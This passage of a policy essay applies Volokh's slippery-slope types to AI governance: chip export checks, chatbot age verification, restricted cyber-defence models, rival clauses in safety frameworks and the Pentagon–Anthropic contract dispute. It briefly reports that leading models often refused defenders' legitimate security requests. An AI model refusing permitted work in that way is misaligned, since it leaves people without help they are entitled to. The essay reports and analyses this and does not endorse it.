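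If the screening would have saved $2 million, though, the department would have paid for its own approval and gone ahead. With these figures, the platform changes the decision only for uses worth between $20,000 and $520,000. This suggests that shared platforms matter most for the many uses expected to save modest amounts, and less for the few expected to save enormous amounts. Some uses that save a department little may still badly harm the people they affect.

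How much the department saves depends on what the first approval covered. A review of where the platform stores data and who can log in doesn't need repeating for every new use. But it doesn't test whether a new model makes more mistakes than the old one, or whether a model that drafts letters well can judge a benefit claim. If officials treat the platform's approval as covering those questions too, they will underestimate the cost of B.

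Britain is building something similar for the police. In April 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for a centre called Police.AI, which is meant to bring AI tools to all 43 forces in England and Wales. Until now each force has largely decided for itself what to buy and test, which New Statesman reports makes procurement inefficient and more expensive. This is some evidence that a shared centre might save money, but weaker evidence that cost was keeping forces from adopting AI tools, because a force can overpay for a tool and still buy it. The evidence would be stronger if forces that had rejected a particular tool as too expensive adopted it once the centre had paid for the testing and the contract, but the centre is too new for anyone to check this.

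### When a lower price is not a slope

The mechanism needs people who would have accepted B at a lower price. In the camera example they are 18% of voters, and without them B never gets past 42%. The same goes for the hospital whose AI system drafts discharge letters. If its managers oppose unsigned letters because they think patients would be harmed, the money already spent on the system gives them no reason to change their minds. If they wanted unsigned letters all along and had only balked at the price of the system, a doctor who agrees to the signed drafts has removed the obstacle. (Companies may also cling to a project merely because they have already paid for it, which is a different problem.)

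A also has to be the reason that B became cheaper. Suppose B costs 100 from scratch today, but only 30 for someone who has already bought A. Over the next two years, the price of the technology halves, so B costs 15 for someone who bought A and 50 for someone who didn't. A accounts for only 35 points of the fall from 100 to 15, because the other 50 would have happened anyway. Whether that matters depends on how many people would accept B at 15 but not at 50.

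Comparing places that took the first step with similar places that didn't would help to separate the two. If towns without cameras adopt face recognition as quickly as towns that already had them, the old cameras probably made little difference. The same comparison would work for departments with and without an AI platform, although the departments that build one first may simply be keener on AI.

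As AI gets cheaper, refusing A does less to keep B expensive. In the example, refusing A kept the cost of B 70 higher at the start, but only 35 higher two years later. Security reviews and legal powers may be an exception. Falling model prices don't make a department's first security review cheaper, so the head start it would gain from A can last much longer.

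## When a rule or a threat creates demand for stronger measures

In an enforcement-need slope, voters support B because people are flouting A, rather than because A has made B cheap, as in the camera example.

### A lightly enforced marijuana ban

Volokh imagines that marijuana is legal (0) and that the public is considering a ban. The police could enforce the ban lightly (A) or harshly, with intrusive searches and strict penalties (B). As before, changing the law takes 55% of the vote.

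| Voters' view | Share | Ranking | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict marijuana as little as possible | 10% | 0, A, B | No | No | No |
| A ban is a mistake, but an ignored ban is worse | 20% | 0, B, A | No | Yes | No |
| A light ban is good, but harsh enforcement is very bad | 20% | A, 0, B | Yes | No | No |
| A light ban is good, and no ban is very bad | 10% | A, B, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
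| A strict ban is best, but an ignored ban is worse than none | 10% | B, 0, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do everything possible to stop marijuana | 30% | B, A, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A proposal to go straight to the strict ban gets 50% of the vote and fails, but the light ban passes with 60%. Once it is law, a proposal for strict enforcement also gets 60%, because the 20% who thought the ban was a mistake now vote to enforce it, even though they haven't changed their minds about marijuana. They must think the ban is only slightly unwise, since people who thought it was a terrible law would be glad to see others ignore it.

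William Howard Taft, a US president who later became chief justice, opposed Prohibition before it passed because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce. As a judge, he then upheld harsh ways of enforcing it, including warrantless wiretaps.

B needs at least 15 of the 20 percentage points that these voters supply, so it would fail if more than a quarter of them did not support it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, Volokh adds a version in which B needs far fewer of these voters, because 54% want the strict ban from the start and 2% are enough to tip the vote, but he finds this version less plausible.

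Unlike in the camera example, the moderates who want a light ban and hate harsh enforcement can vote to repeal A if they see B coming. Another 40% of voters prefer no ban to a light one, so repeal could pass with 60%. But the 10% who like the strict ban best might hold out for it, which would leave repeal with 50%. After B passes, a return to legal marijuana also gets only 50%.

### Why failure can look like a reason to try harder

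The table holds everyone's opinions fixed, but in practice a failing rule may also change them. Volokh describes a "persistence heuristic", a rule of thumb that people should keep trying to achieve a goal once they have set it. Because people admire persistence and look down on quitters, a politician looks better stepping up enforcement of a flouted law than retreating from it. It is also easier to say that the law is a good idea that needs a bit more enforcement than to admit that it was a bad idea.

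A ban can also make the people who break it less sympathetic. When marijuana is banned, law-abiding dealers leave the trade and criminals replace them, so voters come to see sellers as gangsters rather than harmless shopkeepers.

This could win over even the moderates, who liked A and opposed B. But a rule may fail because nobody checks whether people obey it, or because the burden of obeying it outweighs its benefits. More enforcement makes sense in the first case and may only add to the damage in the second, but people who follow the persistence heuristic would support it in both.

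Volokh suggests four questions for anyone weighing A. What enforcement problems might it bring? What stricter measure might those problems make popular? Would that measure be harmful enough, and likely enough, to justify opposing A? Could something, such as an assurance given in advance, make the stricter measure less likely?

### From export limits to chips that report their location

The United States has for years limited China's access to Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways round the limits. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions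 of dollars. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies avoid smuggling by renting computing power from foreign data centres that contain Nvidia chips.

Charges don't prove guilt, and we can't estimate from a handful of cases what share of the chips is diverted. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

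Members of Congress from both parties responded in May 2025 with the Chip Security Act. It would make the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips before they are exported. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a deadline of 180 days after the bill becomes law, but an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) that August allowed a year. The methods in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "pings", which are signals exchanged between the chip and a trusted server. Sellers would also have to report suspected diversion.

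The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and the case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Senate's version of the annual defence bill also includes it. But the Trump administration hasn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and Congress was still considering it on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

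The export limits made location checks more likely, because without the limits there would be no smuggling to detect. But almost any rule makes its own enforcement more likely, and most people who supported the limits will see the checks as a way to make the limits work. Evidence of Volokh's mechanism would be people who doubted the limits but now back the checks.

There aren't many obvious examples. The bill's leading supporters in Congress already wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so they are more like the 30% who wanted a strict marijuana ban all along. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to encourage whistleblowers to report chip smuggling. Any senators who had doubted the limits evidently didn't block it, but supporting a whistleblower programme is a much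 smaller commitment than supporting the tracking of every chip.

Nvidia, which long resisted tighter export controls, is perhaps the closest thing to a convert. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which it is a member, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review, as cited by Infobae, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tool to verify where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Congress was to question Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that week about how its chips had reached China. Nvidia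 therefore has good reason to offer its own checks before Congress imposes harsher ones, whether or not it minds people flouting the limits.

Other doubters might support location checks because they want looser export limits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that if officials could verify where chips were, American companies could export more of them. Someone who thinks the limits block too many sales could accept that argument without caring about respect for the law. The location checks (B) would then partly replace the export limits (A) instead of enforcing them.

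The more likely slope may start with the location checks. Officials would know that a chip was in China but couldn't switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. Anyone who accepts location reporting but would object to chips that need permission to run therefore has reason to consider how people will react when officials can see smuggled chips working and can't stop them.

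### Age checks for chatbots

Legislators can also write the enforcement into the original rule. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar people under 18 from AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, and would make companies verify users' ages. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* explains that companies couldn't rely only on a typed birth date or a ticked box. They would need a government ID or another reliable method, and could keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary.

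The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, sending it to the full Senate. In June, the House passed its own package of online safety measures for children. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the package as a compromise with an unclear future. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called it "toothless". A Senate committee has advanced rival proposals that also cover chatbots.

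There is much less evidence of evasion here than with chips. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* quotes Hawley's claim that more than 70% of American children use these AI products, but that figure doesn't measure how many lied about their age to get round a limit. The bill's sponsors evidently expect children to type false birth dates, and they are probably right, but their expectation isn't evidence of how many do.

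A voter who likes the ban but dislikes ID checks can see both in the same bill, so the ban is not an earlier step that leads to the checks. The doubts about this bill also differ from those in the marijuana example, where the voters who mattered disliked the restriction but wanted it enforced. Neither Senator Alex Padilla nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has moved from doubting the limit to demanding its enforcement. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), Padilla voted for the bill but worried about the security of the data that age checks would collect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation still objects to the bill on privacy and free expression grounds.

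An earlier draft required age checks for chatbots in general, but the committee narrowed the requirement to companions. A slope could begin later if teenagers turned to general-purpose chatbots for the same conversations. Legislators might then bring back the wider requirement, and adults would have to prove their age to get help with a spreadsheet. Someone who accepts checks only for companions can already answer two of Volokh's questions, because the likely enforcement problem is easy to foresee and Congress has already drafted the stricter measure. It is harder to say how likely that measure is, or what assurance would prevent it, since a later Congress could repeal any promise written into this bill.

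### Stronger AI for defenders

People may also want stronger measures because of a threat, even when there is no rule to enforce. AI models can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. When attackers get such tools, defenders have reason to want better ones, and AI developers have begun to supply them.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public and instead gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners would use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

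In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and health care, in over 15 countries. They had to meet its security requirements. A US government directive interrupted access to the newer Mythos 5 that month, but by August Anthropic was offering it again through a security product. In October it merged the project with another programme and let security teams and some individual researchers apply to join.

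That programme has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains that the lowest covers work such as malware analysis, the middle one adds simulated attacks on systems the applicant is authorised to test, and the highest covers systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government. In a test with 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in none without approval, because the safeguards blocked every first prompt. It succeeded in 4 under the lowest tier and 34 under the middle one.

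OpenAI began its Trusted Access programme in February 2026 as a limited pilot. By April it was extending access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. In August the company divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Blue gives defenders general models with fewer restrictions, and Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 2.0% for the company's general model under Blue.

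Some terms have tightened as the numbers have grown. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, and OpenAI required them to verify their identity and use a physical security key. Organisations in Red needed separate approval for the newest cyber model. Only Red had less restricted use of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, though the company said it was working on extending this to Blue.

Access widened quickly, but this is weak evidence that the first approvals led to the later ones, because Anthropic said at the outset that it wanted the project to grow and that its eventual goal was safe use of such models "at scale". In this respect, Anthropic resembles a voter who wanted B all along and accepted A as a first step.

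The companies justify wider access mainly by what attackers will be able to do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI wanted to equip defenders before attackers could use AI on a large scale. If these forecasts are right, defenders would have wanted stronger models even if Anthropic had turned away its first 50 organisations. This is an arms dynamic, in which each side's tools give the other a reason to get better ones. In Volokh's mechanism, A produces the problem that B addresses, so blocking A removes the demand for B. Here, refusing to equip defenders would leave the attackers' tools unchanged and might make the demand for B more urgent.

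It would be different if the first approval had created the threat, for instance if attackers had stolen the model from one of those 50 organisations. Whether A created the threat also depends on which decision we call A. The threat comes mostly from elsewhere if A is the admission of the 50 organisations, but A did create it if A is the AI industry's decision to build models that can hack. In that case, someone who opposed building them could fairly call the defenders' need for stronger models a consequence of A.

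Some of the demand comes from the companies' earlier steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had found that the leading models often refused their requests. Safeguards meant to stop attackers were also blocking defenders, who therefore wanted exemptions. Here a rule created demand for a weaker measure, the opposite of what happens with marijuana.

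The search for flaws has also created more work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic had said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write the patches. Suppose a software company had approved AI for finding flaws (A) but wanted people to write every fix. It might accept AI-written patches (B) once it had more known flaws than its staff could fix. A would have produced that backlog, so this could be a slippery slope even if no attacker ever got a better tool.

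The use of AI to oversee AI can arise in the same way. A company that lets its AI systems take more actions than its staff can check creates a need for automated checks. Employees who would have preferred neither the extra actions nor the automated checks may then support the checks because they think unwatched systems are worse.

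## When a partial permission looks unfair to those left out

Some people would rather have either extreme than a middle option that treats some parties better than others. Volokh calls the result an equality slope, and his main example is school choice. At first the state pays only for public schools (0). It could then give parents vouchers for secular private schools only (A), or for any private school, including religious ones (B).

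Volokh divides the voters in the same proportions as in his marijuana example, so vouchers for all private schools would fail as a single proposal but pass in two steps. The swing voters are the 20% who oppose vouchers but think a voucher program that excludes religious schools is worse than one that includes them.

In the marijuana example, the swing voters change sides only if people flout the ban. In the voucher example, A can work as intended and still lead to B. The voucher law excludes religious schools from the first day, so people who want only secular vouchers have a better chance of seeing the danger before they vote. B passes even though most voters in the example accept that a law may treat secular and religious schools differently.

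But this slope happens only if the swing voters dislike the unequal treatment more than they dislike the extra harm of B. Suppose a voter thinks all vouchers waste money, and scores secular vouchers at −4 and vouchers for all at −6, compared with having none. If the exclusion bothers her by 3 points, secular vouchers fall to −7 and she votes to extend them, but if it bothers her by only 1 point, they fall to −5 and she votes against the extension. Volokh doesn't estimate how many voters dislike the unequal treatment enough, and there are probably fewer of them when B is dangerous. Someone might think it unfair that only 50 companies can use an AI model that is good at hacking, and still prefer that to giving it to everyone.

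### When a court does the extending

The slope can occur even if no voter or legislator thinks this way. A legislature may like vouchers for secular schools best, but a court may hold that the constitution forbids discrimination against religious schools. The judges would accept no vouchers or vouchers for all schools, but not vouchers for secular schools alone.

If a court strikes down the secular voucher programme, the state might be left with no vouchers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* adds that parents who had used the programme would then press the legislature to bring it back with religious schools included. Legislators who would once have chosen no vouchers over vouchers for all might now choose vouchers for all.

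Equality rules can also lead to less regulation. Suppose a legislature bans picketing outside people's homes but exempts labour disputes. A court will probably strike down the whole ban because the exemption favours one subject of speech over others, and everyone will then be free to picket. People who supported the ban and accepted the exemption as a harmless concession would lose the ban because of that exemption.

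Volokh proposes that courts apply equality rules leniently. American courts already do this for many equal-protection claims by asking only whether the legislature had some rational basis for the line it drew. A lenient test makes it safer for legislators to vote for a limited programme, but it also protects lines they drew for bad reasons. Courts would presumably apply the lenient test to most rules about which companies may use an AI system, so an excluded company would have to persuade legislators or officials instead of judges.

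### When a distinction is too much trouble to apply

A middle option can also fail because it is hard to administer. Volokh imagines a rule of criminal procedure with an exception for especially serious crimes. Judges don't like to contradict a legislature that calls a crime serious, so they may apply the exception to more and more crimes. Similarly, the Supreme Court first gave broad protection to traditional religious practices central to well-established religions. It later extended the protection to unusual beliefs and less central ones, partly because the justices thought secular courts should not decide what was central to a religion.

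In the second example, the judges could have investigated but thought it improper. Volokh reports a similar argument from a Dutch doctor about assisted suicide. The doctor thought people should be allowed to choose it to spare their families a burden, just as they may choose it to escape unbearable suffering, because he saw no principled way to distinguish the family's influence from that of religion or upbringing. If doctors or judges find it disrespectful to rank patients' reasons, they may stop doing so, which would turn a narrow permission into a broad one.

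Suppose the hospital whose AI system drafts discharge letters decides that doctors must sign the complicated letters, while routine ones can go out unsigned. It sends 200 letters a day, of which 50 are complicated. Reading and signing a letter takes two minutes, and deciding whether it is routine takes a minute and a half. Sorting all 200 letters would take 300 minutes and signing the complicated ones another 100, for a total of 400. Signing every letter without sorting would also take 400 minutes, so the distinction saves no time. The managers will probably drop it, but we can't tell from these figures whether they will go back to requiring signatures on every letter or stop requiring them altogether. A doctor who accepted the distinction as a compromise should ask how long it takes to apply.

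### Matching a rival

A company held to a stricter rule than its rivals may object because it thinks the difference is unfair or because it is losing customers to them. Only the first objection is an example of the equality slope. A company that matches a rival to keep its customers need not believe in equal treatment, and may be happy with unequal rules that favour it.

Perceived unfairness and competitive pressure also have different remedies. A company that feels unfairly treated might be satisfied by a good reason for the difference, published criteria or a chance to appeal, but none of these will bring back customers it has lost. A rule that binds its rivals would relieve the competitive pressure, and so would customers who preferred the more careful company.

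OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing its models' most dangerous capabilities, has included a clause about rivals since April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Anthropic removed its pause pledge entirely, whereas OpenAI kept its requirements and described in advance when it might loosen them.

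Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI's reasoning seems to be that safeguards prevent less harm once somebody else has released a dangerous system without them. The clause isn't really a demand for equal treatment, because a company demanding that would want to be as lax as its rival, and OpenAI promises to remain stricter.

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% while every developer keeps its safeguards, and 3% once one of them releases an unprotected model. If a second developer then relaxes its own safeguards, the chance rises to 3.1%, and that developer can fairly call its contribution small. But if ten developers follow the first and each adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance reaches 4%, and none of the ten will feel responsible for much of the increase. If the first developer expects the others to follow, it should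 count that extra percentage point as part of the risk of its own release.

OpenAI's promise to remain stricter sets a minimum that depends on the least careful rival's safeguards. If that rival cuts them again, OpenAI may cut its own again too. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and losing customers could influence its judgement even though the clause doesn't mention customer losses.

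It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other developer has relaxed its safeguards under such a clause. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least be able to tell when it uses its clause.

Laws can limit how far a company follows its rivals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that some of its practices go beyond the law. The clause about rivals lets OpenAI loosen only those extra practices, since a competitor's carelessness doesn't excuse it from a legal duty. The clause therefore matters less as the law requires more of every developer.

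### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Customers can also demand that every supplier accept the same terms. In 2026 the US Defense Department clashed with Anthropic over such a demand. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

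In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI services contract.

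Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February and gave it until the 27th to agree. He said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns. Anthropic refused, and on the 27th President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it.

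OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines, including the two Anthropic had insisted on, though the contract protects them differently.

| | Department's demand | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | Any lawful use | Most restrictions dropped | All lawful purposes |
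| Surveillance of Americans | No limit beyond the law | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable law |
| Autonomous weapons | No limit beyond the law | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Means of control | | Contract only | Contract, plus cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safeguards and its staff |

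OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it forbids nothing where neither law nor policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, and that a model available only through the cloud can't power fully autonomous weapons. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, said that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". But OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal, and it didn't add the explicit language on surveillance until 2 March. So it is hard to be sure that Anthropic turned down exactly what OpenAI signed.

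### Was it about equal treatment?

The restricted version of Claude can't have been as unacceptable to the department as its public statements suggested. The department wanted Claude without restrictions and announced that it would rather have no Claude than Claude with them, which seemed to be the preferences that make a middle option unstable. But it had used the restricted version for well over a year, and had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. On 4 March, after the formal designation, an under secretary was still sending Anthropic draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

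The department's stated reason was control over military decisions, which would have applied even if Anthropic had been the only supplier. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, likewise argued that a company can't both become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Neither argument depends on fairness to other suppliers. Hegseth's remark about those suppliers was closer to ordinary bargaining, since a buyer with alternatives can insist on its terms.

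One of the restrictions in the dispute may have been hard to administer. The under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Nobody would want to do that during an operation, though a clearer list of exceptions might have solved the problem. Permitting "any lawful use" removes the need to call, but somebody still has to decide what is lawful, and OpenAI needed extra wording on that point within days.

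The closest thing to an equality claim came from OpenAI, which asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the industry, and it would have had little reason to ask if it had only wanted to keep a rival's customers. It may also have wanted to look less like a company that had profited from a rival's punishment, but its request was still for equal treatment.

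A supplier deciding based only on its customers would have had reasons both to accept the department's terms and to refuse them. Anthropic told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that removals of OpenAI's ChatGPT app surged by nearly 300% after its deal, while Claude became the most downloaded app in the country for a time. In an April order quoted by Reason, an appeals court noted evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal. App downloads are a poor measure of revenue, though, and the surge may have been brief.

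### How the courts ruled

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favour. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that one of the statutes did not allow the designation. She also said the department could choose its own AI supplier, so Anthropic had no right to a contract on its own terms.

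On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy on AI safety. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent, while the majority thought it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever its developer intended.

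In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse argues that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the department can still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from department work.

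The department had tried to move from restricted use (A) to any lawful use (B), but it ended up excluding Anthropic, an outcome closer to 0. As with the vouchers that a court strikes down, we can know that a middle option is unstable without knowing whether 0 or B will replace it. The exclusion may still make B more likely elsewhere. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the next supplier that wants an exception will know that it risks losing defence contractors' business as well as the department's. OpenAI's red lines are some evidence that suppliers can still get limits if they accept the general term first.

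### Access to restricted models

Developers create a different kind of inequality when they give a powerful model to only some organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Government agencies soon got access too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos that spring, while the government was defending its ban on Anthropic in court. Anthropic had briefed officials on the model and offered it to government partners. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the agencies complained of being left out. They seem to have wanted a useful tool, which is enough to explain why access widened.

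An excluded company could have a real complaint about fairness. Suppose a regional bank runs the same software as JPMorganChase, one of the first partners, but has to wait months for the model. The bank might say that its customers deserve the same protection, or worry that they will move to a bank that looks safer. The developer can meet most of the complaint about protection by making sure the bank quickly gets fixes for the flaws that others find, and can do the same for a country whose hospitals use the affected software. Fixes will help less with the worry about losing customers, because JPMorganChase can still advertise that it has the model.

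Fixes also avoid the main risk of widening access, which is that every additional user gives attackers another chance to steal or misuse the model. Someone who objects to the unequal access but takes that risk seriously might accept the fixes and leave the list of users unchanged.

Administration costs could widen access even if nobody complains. A developer that admits only "critical" organisations has to decide whether a payroll company or a small water supplier is critical, then defend that decision to everyone it refuses. Admitting any security team that can prove its identity might be easier. Anthropic's move from chosen partners towards open applications fits this account, but the company had planned to widen access anyway, so neither the burden of choosing nor a sense of unfairness need have caused the move.

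## When official approval changes what people think is acceptable

In an attitude-altering slope, people come to think better of B because A is already law. This differs from the camera, marijuana and voucher examples, where swing voters change their votes without thinking any better of B.

Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who favoured a total gun ban, openly hoped for this kind of slope. Volokh quotes his claim that a ban on assault weapons was purely symbolic and that its real use was to "desensitize the public" before confiscation. But "desensitize" doesn't explain much, since someone who liked the first ban and hated the idea of confiscation could presumably support the ban and still refuse confiscation.

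### Treating the law as evidence

Volokh's explanation starts with rational ignorance, which means not studying a question because the effort would outweigh the benefit of a better-informed opinion. Suppose somebody asks a busy woman whether peyote is dangerous. She knows little about drugs, but she knows that peyote is illegal and assumes that Congress consulted experts before banning it. She thinks Congress is usually right, so she concludes that peyote is probably dangerous. If Congress then proposes to ban a similar plant, she will be more willing to agree than if peyote had been legal.

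When a law allows A, someone may take the law as evidence that A is right, guess at the reason for it, and apply that reason to B. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic, after the fallacy of assuming that whatever the law allows must be proper. Taking the law as evidence can be reasonable if lawmakers know more about the subject than that person does.

Approval changes some people's views more than others'. Suppose a voter thinks an AI system for renewing prescriptions is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and believes that regulators approve 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If regulators approve this one, her confidence that it is safe should rise from 50% to 80%. A voter with the same beliefs about regulators who began only 5% confident that the system was safe would end up 17% confident. And if the first voter thought that regulators approved 70% of unsafe systems, their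 approval would raise her confidence only to 53%.

Volokh conjectures that these slopes are more likely when a swing group has no strong feelings on the subject, when many voters are pragmatists rather than ideologues, when the public trusts the legal system in that area, and when the subject seems complex enough to need experts. He considers all four conjectures plausible but unproven. The arithmetic above fits the first and third.

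The problem for someone who thinks A is right is that other people may guess wrongly about why it is right. She has little reason to worry that they will come to agree with her about A itself.

### Inferring a narrow reason or a broad one

Volokh's example is a camera that photographs drivers who run red lights. Some people will infer that the government may use cameras to catch drivers breaking traffic laws. Others will infer that it may record whatever anyone does in public. If somebody later proposes cameras across the city to prevent street crime, only the second inference supports the proposal. A voter who likes the red-light cameras but opposes the city-wide ones therefore has to consider which inference other people will draw.

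She can't settle this by reading the speeches made for A, since people may forget the debate and remember only the law. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. It did so partly because callers know the phone company keeps such records, since they see their long-distance calls on the monthly bill. When Congress considered similar tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, that reason didn't apply well to internet use, and people had stopped discussing it. Both sides argued about how closely the internet resembled the telephone, and few people asked whether the Court had been right.

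The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* includes a rough count of how often people drop a qualification. Justice Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect someone who *falsely* shouted fire in a theatre. Volokh searched a news database for the phrase and got 333 results from before 2002, only 72 of which included "falsely". A speaker who omits the word can use Holmes to argue against true speech.

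Volokh chose these cases because they illustrate his point, so we can't use them to estimate how often a limited reason turns into a broad one. But such a shift is easy to imagine at the hospital whose AI system drafts discharge letters. The managers approved the drafts because a doctor would read and sign each one. Five years later, new staff may know only that the hospital approved AI letters.

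### Attitudes after the same-sex marriage ruling

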